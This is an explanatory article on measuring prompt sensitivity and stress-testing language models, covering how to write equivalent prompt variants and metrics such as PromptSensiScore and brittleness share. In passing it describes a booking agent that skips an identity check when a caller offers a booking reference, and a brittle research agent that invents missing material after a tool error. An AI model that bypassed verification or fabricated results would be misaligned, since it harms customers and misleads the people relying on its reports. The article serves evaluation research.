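# Prompt sensitivity and stress testing: measuring how much AI outputs change with the input

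## What are prompt sensitivity and stress testing?

Prompt sensitivity is how much an AI system's outputs change when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning. A stress test makes the system's inputs or working conditions harder than normal and records how its performance declines. The researchers, companies and public institutes that test AI systems measure prompt sensitivity and run stress tests to find out whether a system that does well on a test would also do well with ordinary users, who misspell words and phrase the same request in many ways.

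*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of two instructions that should have the same effect. Suppose two customers send these messages to a customer-service system that runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text in reply. The system should find the right account, apply the same cancellation rules and end the same service in both cases, though one reply can be longer and warmer than the other. If the first customer's subscription ends but the second customer gets a page about upgrades, the difference in phrasing has changed the outcome when it shouldn't have.

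Even the two requests in this simple pair aren't always equivalent. At a company whose subscriptions contain several plans, "end my plan" may be a request to drop one plan and keep the rest, which calls for a different response. Whether two wordings are equivalent therefore depends on the task. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable criterion: a change to a prompt preserves its meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it.

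### The parts of a test

A prompt is everything the model receives for one request, including the instructions, the question and any accompanying documents. Evaluators usually write a template, a reusable frame such as "Answer the following question with a single letter" followed by a gap, and a program fills the gap with one question after another. An item is the question or task itself, however it is worded. A prompt variant is one wording or layout of an item, so the two customers above sent two variants of one item. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with an agreed way of marking them, and accuracy is the share of items the system gets right. Terms vary slightly between groups. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated testing from an international network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, uses "test item" for an item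 and "trial" for a single attempt at one.

Many prompts also contain few-shot examples, a handful of solved questions that the evaluator places before the real one to show what kind of answer to give. These examples are part of the input, though they usually add nothing to the facts of the question. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists the choice and order of these examples among the factors that affect outputs. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes more broadly that a prompt both specifies a task and influences which task the model infers.

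Outputs can also vary by chance. A language model writes in small pieces, and for each piece it computes a probability for every candidate. The temperature setting controls how readily the system picks a candidate other than the most probable one. At a high temperature, the same prompt gives varied replies. At zero, the system should in theory always pick the most probable candidate and so repeat itself exactly. But NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because the provider's servers process requests in batches. Rabanser and colleagues also point to rounding in computer arithmetic, where the order of operations can affect the result. A tiny numerical difference is enough to change which of two almost equally probable candidates is picked, and the two texts can differ from that point on.

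Finally, someone or something has to mark the answers. Rule-based scoring uses a fixed test. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, mark answers to factual questions by checking whether they contain the expected string of text. Other rules compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. The alternative is an LLM judge, a second large language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. The choice affects how much instability an evaluator sees. A rule that looks for the word "cancelled" would fail the reply "Your plan has now ended" and record a change even though the customer noticed none. A judge would probably pass that reply, but judges also make mistakes, and NAAIMES tells evaluators to check them against human markers on a representative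 sample.

### Four experiments

People often use "robustness" for several kinds of stability at once. A draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances" (quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). This definition is broad enough to cover four quite different experiments.

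| Experiment | What varies | What ought to stay constant | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing; the identical prompt goes in again | The outcome | Chance affects the result |
| Rewording | Wording or layout, with the meaning fixed | The outcome | The result depends on phrasing |
| Stress | Difficulty of the input or the working conditions, often in steps | The outcome, for as long as the task remains possible | Performance gives way at that level of difficulty |
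| Attack | Whatever an opponent tries next | The correct outcome and the system's own rules | At least one damaging input exists |

**Repetition.** Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's system that receives "Can I get a refund for order #12345?" five times under identical conditions, approves the refund three times and denies it twice. The policy and the customer are the same each time, so the difference is purely run-to-run variation. This is a legal and reputational problem for the airline, and it also complicates every other comparison an evaluator makes. An evaluator might test two wordings of the request once each and get one approval and one denial. But if the system approves 60% of the time regardless of wording, two independent attempts will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a single disagreement is almost no evidence that the wording matters.

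In a rewording test, the evaluator changes the prompt in ways that ordinary users do. Ackerman and colleagues change capitalisation, remove punctuation, add typos from hitting a neighbouring key, and paraphrase the whole prompt. They point out that such changes can help as well as hurt, since a model may get an item wrong in its original wording but right in another. A model therefore fails this test if the correctness of its answers depends on phrasing at all, even if its score doesn't drop. That dependence leaves users hunting for what Rabanser and colleagues call "magic words".

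It is hard to reword a prompt without changing its meaning. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave models a table of gene measurements and asked for a ranked list of genes, using two prompts meant to be equivalent. One put more weight on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect. Riasat concedes that any difference between the lists may partly reflect a real difference in the instructions. It seems fair to add that a careful human assistant might also have returned two different lists.

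In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) stress-tests language models by altering school mathematics problems in seven ways, each at five levels. For most of these alterations, a higher level means more of the same change, such as heavier spelling damage or more irrelevant sentences. Comparing results across levels shows how performance declines, which a single average would hide. A system that gets slightly worse at each level could have the same average as one that is flawless up to the third level and then collapses, and someone deciding where to use them would want to be able to tell them apart.

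Golsefid counts paraphrasing and reformatting among the seven, which suggests that rewording and stress differ partly in degree. The same typo can be used in either experiment, but in a stress test the evaluator keeps increasing the difficulty to see where performance breaks down.

A stress test can also disrupt a system's environment. Many current systems are agents, which carry out a task over several steps using tools such as search engines or databases, and these tools can fail. In another example from Rabanser and colleagues, a research agent's search tool returns an error halfway through a job. A sound agent retries, tries another search engine and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle one may conclude from the error that there was nothing to find, or make up the missing material. Some loss of performance is acceptable under stress, but not when a prompt is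 only reworded, because stress can remove information the system needs. If noise in a message has wiped out the account number, no system can cancel the right account, and the best response is to ask for the number again.

In an **attack**, an opponent reads the system's reply, adjusts the input and tries again. This feedback distinguishes an attack from stress more than a hostile tone does. Golsefid's conflicting instructions range from a mild "perhaps" to lines falsely attributed to an administrator. They are a form of stress, though they look like attacks, because the evaluator writes them without searching for inputs that break a particular model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does not measure stability against opponents because approximating the worst case takes many adaptive queries, which is infeasible at the scale of its tests.

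Rabanser and colleagues describe a booking agent that skips its identity check when the caller volunteers a booking reference. This does no harm when callers are honest, so a test made up of honest requests might never count it as a failure. But someone who guesses a reference number can exploit the same shortcut. A successful attack therefore shows that a weakness exists but gives little indication of how often ordinary users would run into it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) similarly describes adversarial inputs as worst cases, a special kind of noise that is rare in real use.

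*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's page, also separates the two. One paragraph covers high-risk systems' resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and another covers their resilience to third parties who exploit vulnerabilities.

### What a single score leaves out

A benchmark result usually comes from one wording of each item, and often from one run. If a system gets 60 out of 100 items right, it might answer the same 60 correctly every time and in every wording. It might instead have a 60% chance of answering each item correctly on every attempt, and so fail on different items in each run. Or it might get 60 right in this wording and a different set of 60 right in another, in which case even a second test with new wording would show the same average. Any of these systems might also drop to 20 correct answers when the messages contain typing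 errors, or fail against the first person who deliberately tries to break it.

Researchers at Princeton University stress the difference between the first two of these systems. If failures fall on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, an operator can work around them, for example by sending those tasks to a person, but this doesn't work when the failures change from run to run.

Romanou and colleagues describe the same problem in statistical terms. A single accuracy figure from a single prompt mixes the difficulty of the items with the effect of their wording. Adding items makes the average for that wording more precise but does not separate the two effects. To separate them from each other and from chance, an evaluator has to write several variants of each item and send each variant several times. Romanou and colleagues sent each variant only once, so the variation they attribute to wording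 may include some chance, and they treat it as an upper limit. There are several ways to quantify how much the outputs change, and they do not all measure the same thing.

### Stability is not correctness

A system should ignore the changes described so far, but it must respond to changes in meaning. "Cancel my subscription" and "do not cancel my subscription" are closer in spelling than the two requests at the start, yet they call for opposite actions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses "invariance" for the requirement that the output stay the same when the meaning does, and "equivariance" for the requirement that the output change when the meaning changes. Equivariance is harder to test automatically because anyone who changes a question's meaning must also supply the new correct answer, and no general procedure does that well.

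Golsefid's stress test includes one such change. Six of its seven kinds of pressure leave the answer to the mathematics problem unchanged. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, for instance by removing a quantity needed for the calculation or by basing the question on an impossible premise. The system should then refuse or say what is wrong with the question. If it produces a number, it fails, even if its earlier answers were steady.

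A customer-service system that replied "I have cancelled your subscription" to every message, and then cancelled the subscription, would be perfectly stable but useless. Its output would stay the same if a message were repeated, reworded, mistyped or written to manipulate it. It would also get full marks on a benchmark made up only of cancellation requests, which is a reason to include items whose correct answers differ.

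Milder versions of this are a practical worry. Ackerman and colleagues note that a model can be robust and still perform poorly, or do well on the original questions and badly on their variants. Riasat's gene task distinguishes four properties that make a useful checklist. Stability is whether repeated runs return the same list. Correctness is whether the list matches the one that standard statistical software computes from the table. Prompt sensitivity is how much the list changes between the two wordings, and output validity is whether every gene on the list appears in the table. A list can be identical across ten runs and wrong every time, and someone who checked only for agreement between runs would miss the error.

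Rabanser and colleagues grant that the distinction would be pointless for a system that is always right, since it would also always be consistent. But they argue that current systems are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks keep appearing as systems improve. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. An automated software pipeline should give identical results for identical inputs, but a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time would score high on consistency and be badly suited to its purpose.

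## How do evaluators write different prompts that ask the same thing?

Evaluators can easily write several variants of an item, but confirming that the variants are equivalent is harder. If one variant is accidentally a harder question, a lower score on it is not evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

Take the multiple-choice question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", with the options A. Venus, B. Mercury and C. Mars. These are the main ways to alter it:

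| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout | "QUESTION - … ANSWER - …" in place of "Question: … Answer: …" |
| Instruction template | "Pick the right option and reply with its letter" in place of "Answer the following question with a single letter" |
| Order of the options | A. Mercury, B. Mars, C. Venus |
| Synonym | "Which planet is nearest to the Sun?" |
| Syntax | "The planet closest to the Sun is which of these?" |
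| Free paraphrase by a language model | "Of the planets listed, which one orbits at the smallest distance from the Sun?" |
| Typos and spacing | "Whcih planet is clo sest to the Sun?" |
| Padding | Five quotation marks before the question and five after it |
| Persona or emotional phrase | "You are an astronomy teacher" or "Please get this right, it matters a lot to me" |

Layouts and instructions belong to the template, so an evaluator can write a few by hand and reuse them for every item. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, wrote twelve templates this way. Three were plain, three gave the model a role, three added emotional encouragement and three specified the form of the output. Typos and paraphrases change the question itself, so each item needs its own variants. A large benchmark needs thousands of these variants, so software usually writes them and nobody reads most of them.

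Romanou and colleagues automate fifteen such changes in Brittlebench. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes three paraphrases of each question: one with new vocabulary, one with new sentence structure and one with no rules. A software library adds the typos. By default, it gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is more typos than most people make. It leaves equations alone, because a typo in a formula would change the problem.

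When evaluators reorder the options, they also have to update the answer key. If Mercury is the correct answer and moves from B to A, the key must change to A. Reordering breaks some items, because an option such as "both A and B" means something else once A and B have moved. Romanou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the order of the options affected accuracy, but none of their own fifteen changes reorders the options.

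### A grammar for layouts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives the strictest definition of equivalence. Its tool, FormatSpread, builds prompt layouts from a grammar, a small set of rules for combining parts.

The basic part is a field. It consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a gap for the text of the item. A casing rule can turn the descriptor into "PASSAGE" or "passage". A connector, such as a line break or a comma, joins the fields into a format. Answer options need a further rule because they form a numbered list:

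```
field  = casing(descriptor) + separator + text
format = field 1 + connector + field 2 + connector + ...
label  = casing(descriptor) + gap + wrapper(number)
```

In "Option (B)", the descriptor is "Option", the gap is one space, the number is written as a capital letter and the wrapper is a pair of round brackets. Sclar and colleagues allow six number styles, including digits and Roman numerals, and six wrappers, which gives 36 ways to mark the same option even with the same descriptor and gap. The gap can be empty, one space, two spaces or a tab.

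Sclar and colleagues count two prompt formats as equivalent if the same rules build them, with the same structure and the same descriptors. "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" but not to "Text: … Answer: …", even though most readers would see no difference in meaning. The definition excludes synonyms on purpose, so that nobody has to judge whether two words mean the same thing.

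Further restrictions keep the formats natural and consistent. If the fields sit on one line, a separator can't contain a line break. Separators that match in the original format have to change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of "A or B" in the instruction has to change too. Otherwise the prompt would contradict itself, and any drop in accuracy would be due to the evaluator's mistake rather than the new format. To test whether the formats were realistic, Sclar and colleagues confirmed that the grammar can produce the layouts of more than 100 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with human-written instructions.

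### What FormatSpread found in 2023

Sclar and colleagues ran the test on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with several models, including Meta's LLaMA-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed so that only the layout varied. For each task, they drew ten equivalent formats at random and measured the spread between the best and worst scores. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. With LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between equivalent formats reached 76 points.

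A test of only ten formats can easily miss the best and worst ones. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for these extremes, the widest gap between them for LLaMA-2-70B was 87.6 points.

Sometimes a single formatting change had a large effect on accuracy. In one task, which was to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype, accuracy was 4.3% with the layout "passage: … answer: …" and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among four labels would get about 25%, so the colons probably biased the model towards particular wrong labels.

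Those scores came from comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels. Sclar and colleagues also scored the task by checking whether the model's written answer began with the right label. Under that rule, the version with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%, so the earlier scores don't show that colons are bad for this task.

Most single changes had a much smaller effect. About 11% moved accuracy by five points or more under the probability rule, and 24% did under the text-matching rule. The effects were also hard to predict. A format that beat another with one model beat it with a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

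This is a problem for anyone who compares two models using only one format. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, the probability that the other model led by at least two points in a different format was 0.141, about one in seven. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so small samples can't explain most of them.

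Newer models have long since replaced LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, and the figures are now history rather than a guide to current systems.

### Twenty-six kinds of paraphrase

FormatSpread keeps the wording fixed, while *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) tests which changes of wording matter. It rewords the instructions of 120 tasks using 26 types of change, sorted into six groups: morphology (the form of words), lexicon (word choice), syntax (sentence structure), a mix of lexicon and syntax, discourse (such as switching between direct and indirect speech), and a group for the rest.

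Five openly available models answered 200 examples per task using the original instruction and each of the 26 rewordings, for a total of 3.24 million combinations.

Changes of vocabulary helped most, with a median gain of 1.26%, slightly more than the 1.19% for syntax. The paper is inconsistent about which type ranks second. Its abstract singles out morphology and vocabulary, but its conclusion gives syntax as an example of a change that helped less than morphology. No type improved results consistently across tasks. In summarisation, changes of morphology raised Command R+'s score by 23.6% and lowered LLaMA 3 8B's by 16.4%. An average over such cases is little help in predicting how a given rewording will affect a given model.

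The abstract also gives larger figures for the potential gains from adapting the prompt with specific types of paraphrase, such as a median gain of 6.7% for the model Mixtral 8x7B. Some of that potential is likely to be luck, since anyone who tries 26 variants and keeps the best one will tend to see an improvement.

Wahle and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Changes in prompt length did not correlate significantly with performance. The successful rewordings also weren't generally closer to a large collection of web text, which stood in for the models' training data.

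More seriously, some of the rewordings don't preserve the meaning. In one example given of a helpful change, "Determine how people feel about this text" becomes "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral". The second version lists the permitted answers, so a person would probably do better with it too, unless the solved examples in the prompt had already made the options clear.

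The type labels are also unreliable. A specially trained version of GPT-3.5 wrote the variants, and such models often make a different change from the one requested. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these models succeeded at 20% of changes to subordinate clauses and 30% of one kind of synonym substitution. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge the mislabeling and argue that the overall trends hold because the sample is so large, but a large sample doesn't correct wrong labels. If many "syntax" variants in fact changed the vocabulary, the two groups would look alike, which may be why only 0.07 percentage points separate them.

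### Checking that the meaning has survived

Evaluators can't check whether two prompts are equivalent by counting the words they share. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, a doctoral thesis (Wahle, 2025), gives "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as paraphrases, though they have no words in common. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" share nearly all their words, but they aren't paraphrases if the club is, for example, a sports club.

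A better automatic check is a similarity score. Software turns each text into lists of numbers that reflect how its words are used and compares the lists. A score near 1 means the texts are very similar. Zhuo and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4 rewrite open-ended questions and report average scores of 0.93 to 0.95 between originals and rewrites. Romanou and colleagues report 0.962 for all their changes except the paraphrases. Evaluators can use these scores to catch a rewrite that strays from the subject, but the scores are less useful for catching a small change that matters, such as an added "not".

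People can notice such differences. Zhuo and colleagues corrected the rewrites by hand, and their human raters put the similarity at 0.88 to 0.92. Romanou and colleagues asked three AI experts to rate GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. When almost every rating is high, agreement between raters means little, because they would agree even if they weren't paying attention. Romanou and colleagues therefore included deliberately poor paraphrases, which made up about 5% of the sample. The raters gave the same score in 90% of cases.

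Under the criterion from the previous section, a variant is fair if it keeps the expected answer and the information needed to reach it. A similarity rating doesn't settle whether it does. Misspellings are acceptable as long as a reader can still answer the question, but even a well-written paraphrase is unfair if it drops a number needed for the answer.

Romanou and colleagues applied this criterion with an LLM judge, GPT-5, using 100 instances for each combination of benchmark and change. They say they did this for every type of change, and report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. But in their appendix, that figure covers the four types most likely to do damage: typos, merged words, split words and the deletion of small words such as "of" and "to". The judge found five failures among 2,400 pairs across six benchmarks. Three expert annotators also labelled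 35 pairs for each combination.

The failures make sense because splitting the phrase "greater than" can disrupt the logic of a question, and removing "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous. If "the price rose to 50" loses its "to", a reader can't tell whether 50 is the new price or the increase.

The 99.8% figure comes from the judge, though, and the annotators may have been stricter. They agreed with the judge in 94.0% of cases. Since the judge rejected almost nothing, most of the other 6% were presumably pairs that the judge accepted and the annotators rejected, if the annotated pairs were typical. A 6% failure rate would still leave most variants sound, but it would not be negligible next to the accuracy drops of 6 to 9 points that Romanou and colleagues measured for word-level changes.

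### Equivalent but not equally hard

A reworded prompt can keep the original's meaning but be easier for a model to answer. Suppose a user types "whats the diff between a virus n a bacteria" and a model rewrites it as "What is the difference between a virus and a bacterium?" The meaning is the same, but the rewrite removes the informal spelling and grammar that a robustness test should include.

Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Most of their models lost little accuracy on GPT-4o's paraphrases, and some improved. The models may handle rewording well, but it's also possible that GPT-4o standardised the language, or that language models do better on text written by other language models. An evaluator can't tell these explanations apart using only model-written paraphrases. Human paraphrases of the same items would help, particularly if they came from ordinary users rather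 than researchers.

Personas have a different weakness because they add something to the prompt. "You are an astronomy teacher" doesn't change which planet is closest to the Sun. But adding "You are a paediatrician" to "How much paracetamol can I take?" implies that the patient is a child, which changes the right answer. Even where the answer stays the same, a persona may legitimately change its length or tone. The explanatory paraphrases in Brittlebench have the same weakness because they add detail to the question. It seems better to report such changes separately from typos and layouts, because a model that responds to new context is often doing what the user wants.

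Finally, real prompts vary in ways that templates don't. Sclar and colleagues concede that some of their formats, such as those that use a double colon as a separator, are unusual in human writing. Someone typing into a chat window would also rarely label a passage "Passage". Layout tests are more relevant to developers, who write a template once and use it thousands of times. Sclar and colleagues accept that a developer who has found a format that works can reasonably keep using it.

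Ordinary users make several mistakes at once, refer back to earlier messages and leave things out. Romanou and colleagues say that their test doesn't fully cover combinations of noise, ambiguity and conversational context. It would be hard to include them while still guaranteeing that every variant has the same answer, because a message that leaves out a necessary detail is realistic but isn't a variant of the same item. FormatSpread provides a strong guarantee of equivalence, but it includes some layouts that few people would write.

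The evaluator's choice of prompt changes also affects the score. Romanou and colleagues point out that a harsher set of changes would make every model look more brittle, so their scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set.

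## Which metrics express how much the outputs change?

An evaluator who writes several variants of each item and marks the answers can arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each item and a column for each prompt variant. Most metrics for prompt sensitivity reduce this grid to one number. Some average each column into a score and compare the scores. Others count how often the answers within each row change between right and wrong. A model can look perfectly stable by the first method and very unstable by the second.

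Suppose a model answers four items with three prompts, and 1 stands for a correct answer.

| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Score | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Let Y(i,j) be the mark for item i with prompt j, and let n be the number of prompts.

### Comparing prompts by their scores

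The simplest metric is the spread, which is the best prompt's score minus the worst prompt's. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean.

```
A(j)   = average of Y(i,j) over all items
spread = highest A(j) − lowest A(j)
SD     = square root of the average of (A(j) − mean of A)²
```

All three prompts score 75%, so the spread and the SD are both zero, but three of the four items change between right and wrong depending on the prompt. Item 2 fails only with prompt 3, item 3 only with prompt 1 and item 4 only with prompt 2, so the scores are equal because each prompt fails one item.

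The spread is still useful for showing how far a published score could have moved with a different prompt. But it depends only on the best and worst prompts, and it can never shrink as the evaluator adds more prompts, so a spread over 10 prompts isn't comparable with one over 300. The SD uses every prompt and doesn't keep growing as prompts are added, though it is less affected by a single disastrous prompt. If 19 prompts score 80% and one scores 20%, the spread is 60 points but the SD is only 13.

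Other metrics compare the variants with the original prompt. Romanou and colleagues report both the spread and the drop, which is the original score minus the worst variant's score. The two differ when some variants score higher than the original. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% across six benchmarks with the original prompts, 76.8% with quotation marks around them and 80.1% with extra spaces around them. Its drop was 1.9 points and its spread was 3.3 points.

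The prompt robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues also starts from the original wording:

```
ratio = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original wording, 1)
```

If prompt 1 is the original in the example, the ratio is 75/75 = 1, a perfect result. The ratio measures relative change, so a fall from 90% to 80% gives 0.89 while a fall from 20% to 10% gives 0.5, though both models lost ten percentage points.

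The cap at 1 is reasonable in a reliability score, since a model shouldn't be penalised for doing better. But a model that improves from 50% to 70% after rewording gets full marks, although its answers plainly depend on the wording. The cap also means that random variation can lower the ratio below 1 but can't raise it above 1, so a model unaffected by wording would average slightly less than 1.

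### Following each item

A stricter metric is the share of items whose correctness is the same on all variants. Only item 1 qualifies in the example, so the share is 25%. Items that the model always gets wrong would also count, because the metric measures stability rather than correctness.

This share is easy to explain, but it falls as the number of variants grows. If a model has a 98% chance of answering an item correctly with any given wording, it will give the same result on three wordings about 94% of the time and on fifty about 36% of the time. The metric also counts an item that fails on one variant in fifty the same as one that fails on half.

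PromptSensiScore (PSS), which Zhuo and colleagues introduced, takes account of how often an item changes. It compares every pair of variants of an item and averages the differences:

```
S(i) = sum of |Y(i,j) − Y(i,k)| over all pairs of prompts j, k
       divided by the number of pairs
PSS  = average of S(i) over all items
```

Three prompts make three pairs. Item 1 never changes, so its S is 0. Each of the other items has one wrong answer and two right ones, so two of its three pairs differ and its S is 2/3. The average over the four items is 0.5. This means that if someone picks an item and two different prompts at random, there is a 50% chance that one answer will be right and the other wrong.

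Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as highly robust when its PSS is below 0.1, though they add that some tasks, such as coding assistance, may require more robustness. This threshold is a convention, and it permits more instability than it may seem to. Zhuo and colleagues used twelve variants for questions with a definite answer. With that many, an item that fails on just one variant has an S of 0.17, so a model could fail this way on 60% of its items and still have a PSS of 0.1.

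### Dividing up the variance

Romanou and colleagues ask what fraction of the variation in correctness comes from wording. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for marks of 0 and 1 with an average accuracy of a, it equals a × (1 − a). In the example, that is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. This total has two parts:

```
V                 = V_item + V_prompt
V_item            = variance of the items' average marks
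V_prompt          = variance of the marks within an item, averaged over items
brittleness share = V_prompt / V
```

V_item measures how consistently some items are harder for the model than others, while V_prompt measures how much the result for the same item changes across prompts. Item 1 has a within-item variance of 0, and each of the others has 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.2222, so the average across all items, V_prompt, is 0.1667. Dividing this by the total variance gives a brittleness share of 0.1667/0.1875, or 89%. The remaining 11% comes from item 1 being easier than the rest.

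For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues sum V_prompt and V separately across the benchmarks before dividing. A benchmark where the model scores near 50% therefore has more influence than one where it scores near 100%, because the total variance is largest at 50%. They also compute a share for each benchmark by summing across models.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, PSS and V_prompt measure the same thing on different scales. If a model gets an item right on k of n variants, each of the k right answers disagrees with each of the n − k wrong ones, so k(n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs disagree.

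```
S(i)                        = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))
within-item variance        = (k/n)(1 − k/n) = k(n − k) / n²
S(i) / within-item variance = 2n / (n − 1)
```

The last line doesn't contain k, so the factor is the same for every item, and PSS = 2n/(n − 1) × V_prompt. With three prompts the factor is 3, and 3 × 0.1667 gives the 0.5 found above. With twelve prompts it is 2.18, and it approaches 2 as the number of prompts grows. The equation holds because a difference of 0 or 1 equals its own square. It no longer holds when a judge gives graded scores such as 0.7.

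The factor matters when an evaluator has only a few variants. If they are a random sample of the ways users might phrase the item, V_prompt will on average be (n − 1)/n of its true size, or half with two variants. The n − 1 in PSS corrects for this. Brittleness shares from experiments with different numbers of variants are therefore slightly harder to compare than PSS values.

Rabanser and colleagues use a metric closely related to these for repeated runs of the same prompt. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, their outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance between runs. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five gets 0.04, close to the minimum of 0.

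### How accuracy affects these numbers

PSS depends partly on accuracy, because the scores of a model that is nearly always right can't vary much between prompts. With twelve prompts, a model that averages 96% can't have a PSS above 0.084, so it passes the 0.1 rule however its errors are distributed, as does a model that averages 4%. On three of their easier benchmarks, Zhuo and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between average score and PSS, with stronger models less sensitive. The limit that accuracy places on PSS must explain some of that pattern.

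Dividing by the total variance removes this dependence but causes the opposite problem. Suppose two models each answer 100 items with ten prompts. The stronger model gets one prompt wrong on each of 20 items and is right everywhere else. Its accuracy is 98%, its PSS is 0.04, and its brittleness share is 92%. The weaker model is always right on 30 items, always wrong on 30, and right with half the prompts on the other 40. Its accuracy is 50%, its PSS is 0.22, and its brittleness share is 40%. Users of the weaker model would see far more changes, even though its brittleness share is lower.

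Romanou and colleagues interpret some high shares similarly. On benchmarks where most of the variance came from wording, they suggest that many models have reached similar competence and now differ mainly in their robustness to wording. A brittleness share is hard to interpret without also knowing the models' accuracy.

### What item-level metrics leave out

The item-level metrics have a gap that appears if items 2, 3 and 4 in the example all fail with prompt 3, instead of each failing with a different prompt.

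| Metric | Failures on different prompts | All failures on prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three prompts | 75%, 75%, 75% | 100%, 100%, 25% |
| Spread | 0 points | 75 points |
| SD | 0 points | 35 points |
| Prompt robustness ratio (prompt 1 as original) | 1 | 0.625 |
| Items with identical correctness | 25% | 25% |
| PSS | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brittleness share | 89% | 89% |

The item-level metrics are the same in both columns, but a developer can stop using prompt 3 if all the failures come from it, whereas no choice of prompt removes failures that are scattered across prompts. V_prompt is the squared SD of the prompts' scores plus a remainder that arises because a prompt's effect varies between items. In the original example, the SD is zero and the remainder accounts for all of V_prompt. If an evaluator reports both the SD and PSS, readers can work out the size of both parts.

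V_prompt can also contain run-to-run variation. In their appendix, Romanou and colleagues give a version with three parts:

```
V = variance between items
  + variance between wordings of an item, after averaging over runs
  + variance between runs of exactly the same prompt
```

Suppose approval is correct in the earlier case of a system that approves a request 60% of the time whatever the wording. With many runs per wording, the evaluator would find almost no variance between wordings and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 between runs of the same wording. With a single run per wording, as in Brittlebench, most of that 0.24 would be counted in V_prompt and raise the brittleness share.

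### Measuring change without an answer key

The metrics so far require known correct answers and treat all wrong answers alike. If a model's answer to "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" changes from Venus to Mars when the question is reworded, PSS records no change because both answers are wrong.

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) proposes two metrics for classification, where a model assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels. One of them, sensitivity, doesn't require an answer key. The evaluator gives the model the same item in many wordings and averages each label's probability across them. At temperature zero, the setting used in the paper, this average is close to the share of wordings that produced the label.

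```
p(c)                   = average probability of label c over the wordings
sensitivity of an item = −[sum of p(c) × ln p(c) over all labels] / ln C
```

C is the number of labels. The part in square brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy. It is zero when every wording gives the same label and largest when all labels are equally common. Dividing by ln C makes the maximum 1.

With six labels and 30 wordings, an item that gets the same label every time has a sensitivity of 0. A split of 27 to 3 between two labels gives 0.18, a split of 15 to 15 gives 0.39, and five of each label gives 1. If the four items in the running example were yes/no questions, three would have a sensitivity of 0.92 and the average across all four would be 0.69.

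A developer can use this metric before paying anyone to label data. The items with the highest sensitivity are good candidates for human inspection. Errica and colleagues report that some of the most sensitive classes in their data were also ambiguous to human readers.

The sensitivity formula can also reflect a model's uncertainty about a single prompt, although Errica and colleagues describe sensitivity as separate from that uncertainty. If a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each under every wording, the formula returns the maximum of 1 even though the wording has no effect. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this by using temperature zero, so that each prompt leads to one label. Anyone applying the formula to raw probabilities would have to subtract the average entropy of the individual prompts from the result.

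Their second metric, consistency, compares items whose correct label is the same, so it does need an answer key:

```
distance(x, z)    = ½ × sum of |p_x(c) − p_z(c)| over all labels
consistency(x, z) = 1 − distance(x, z)
```

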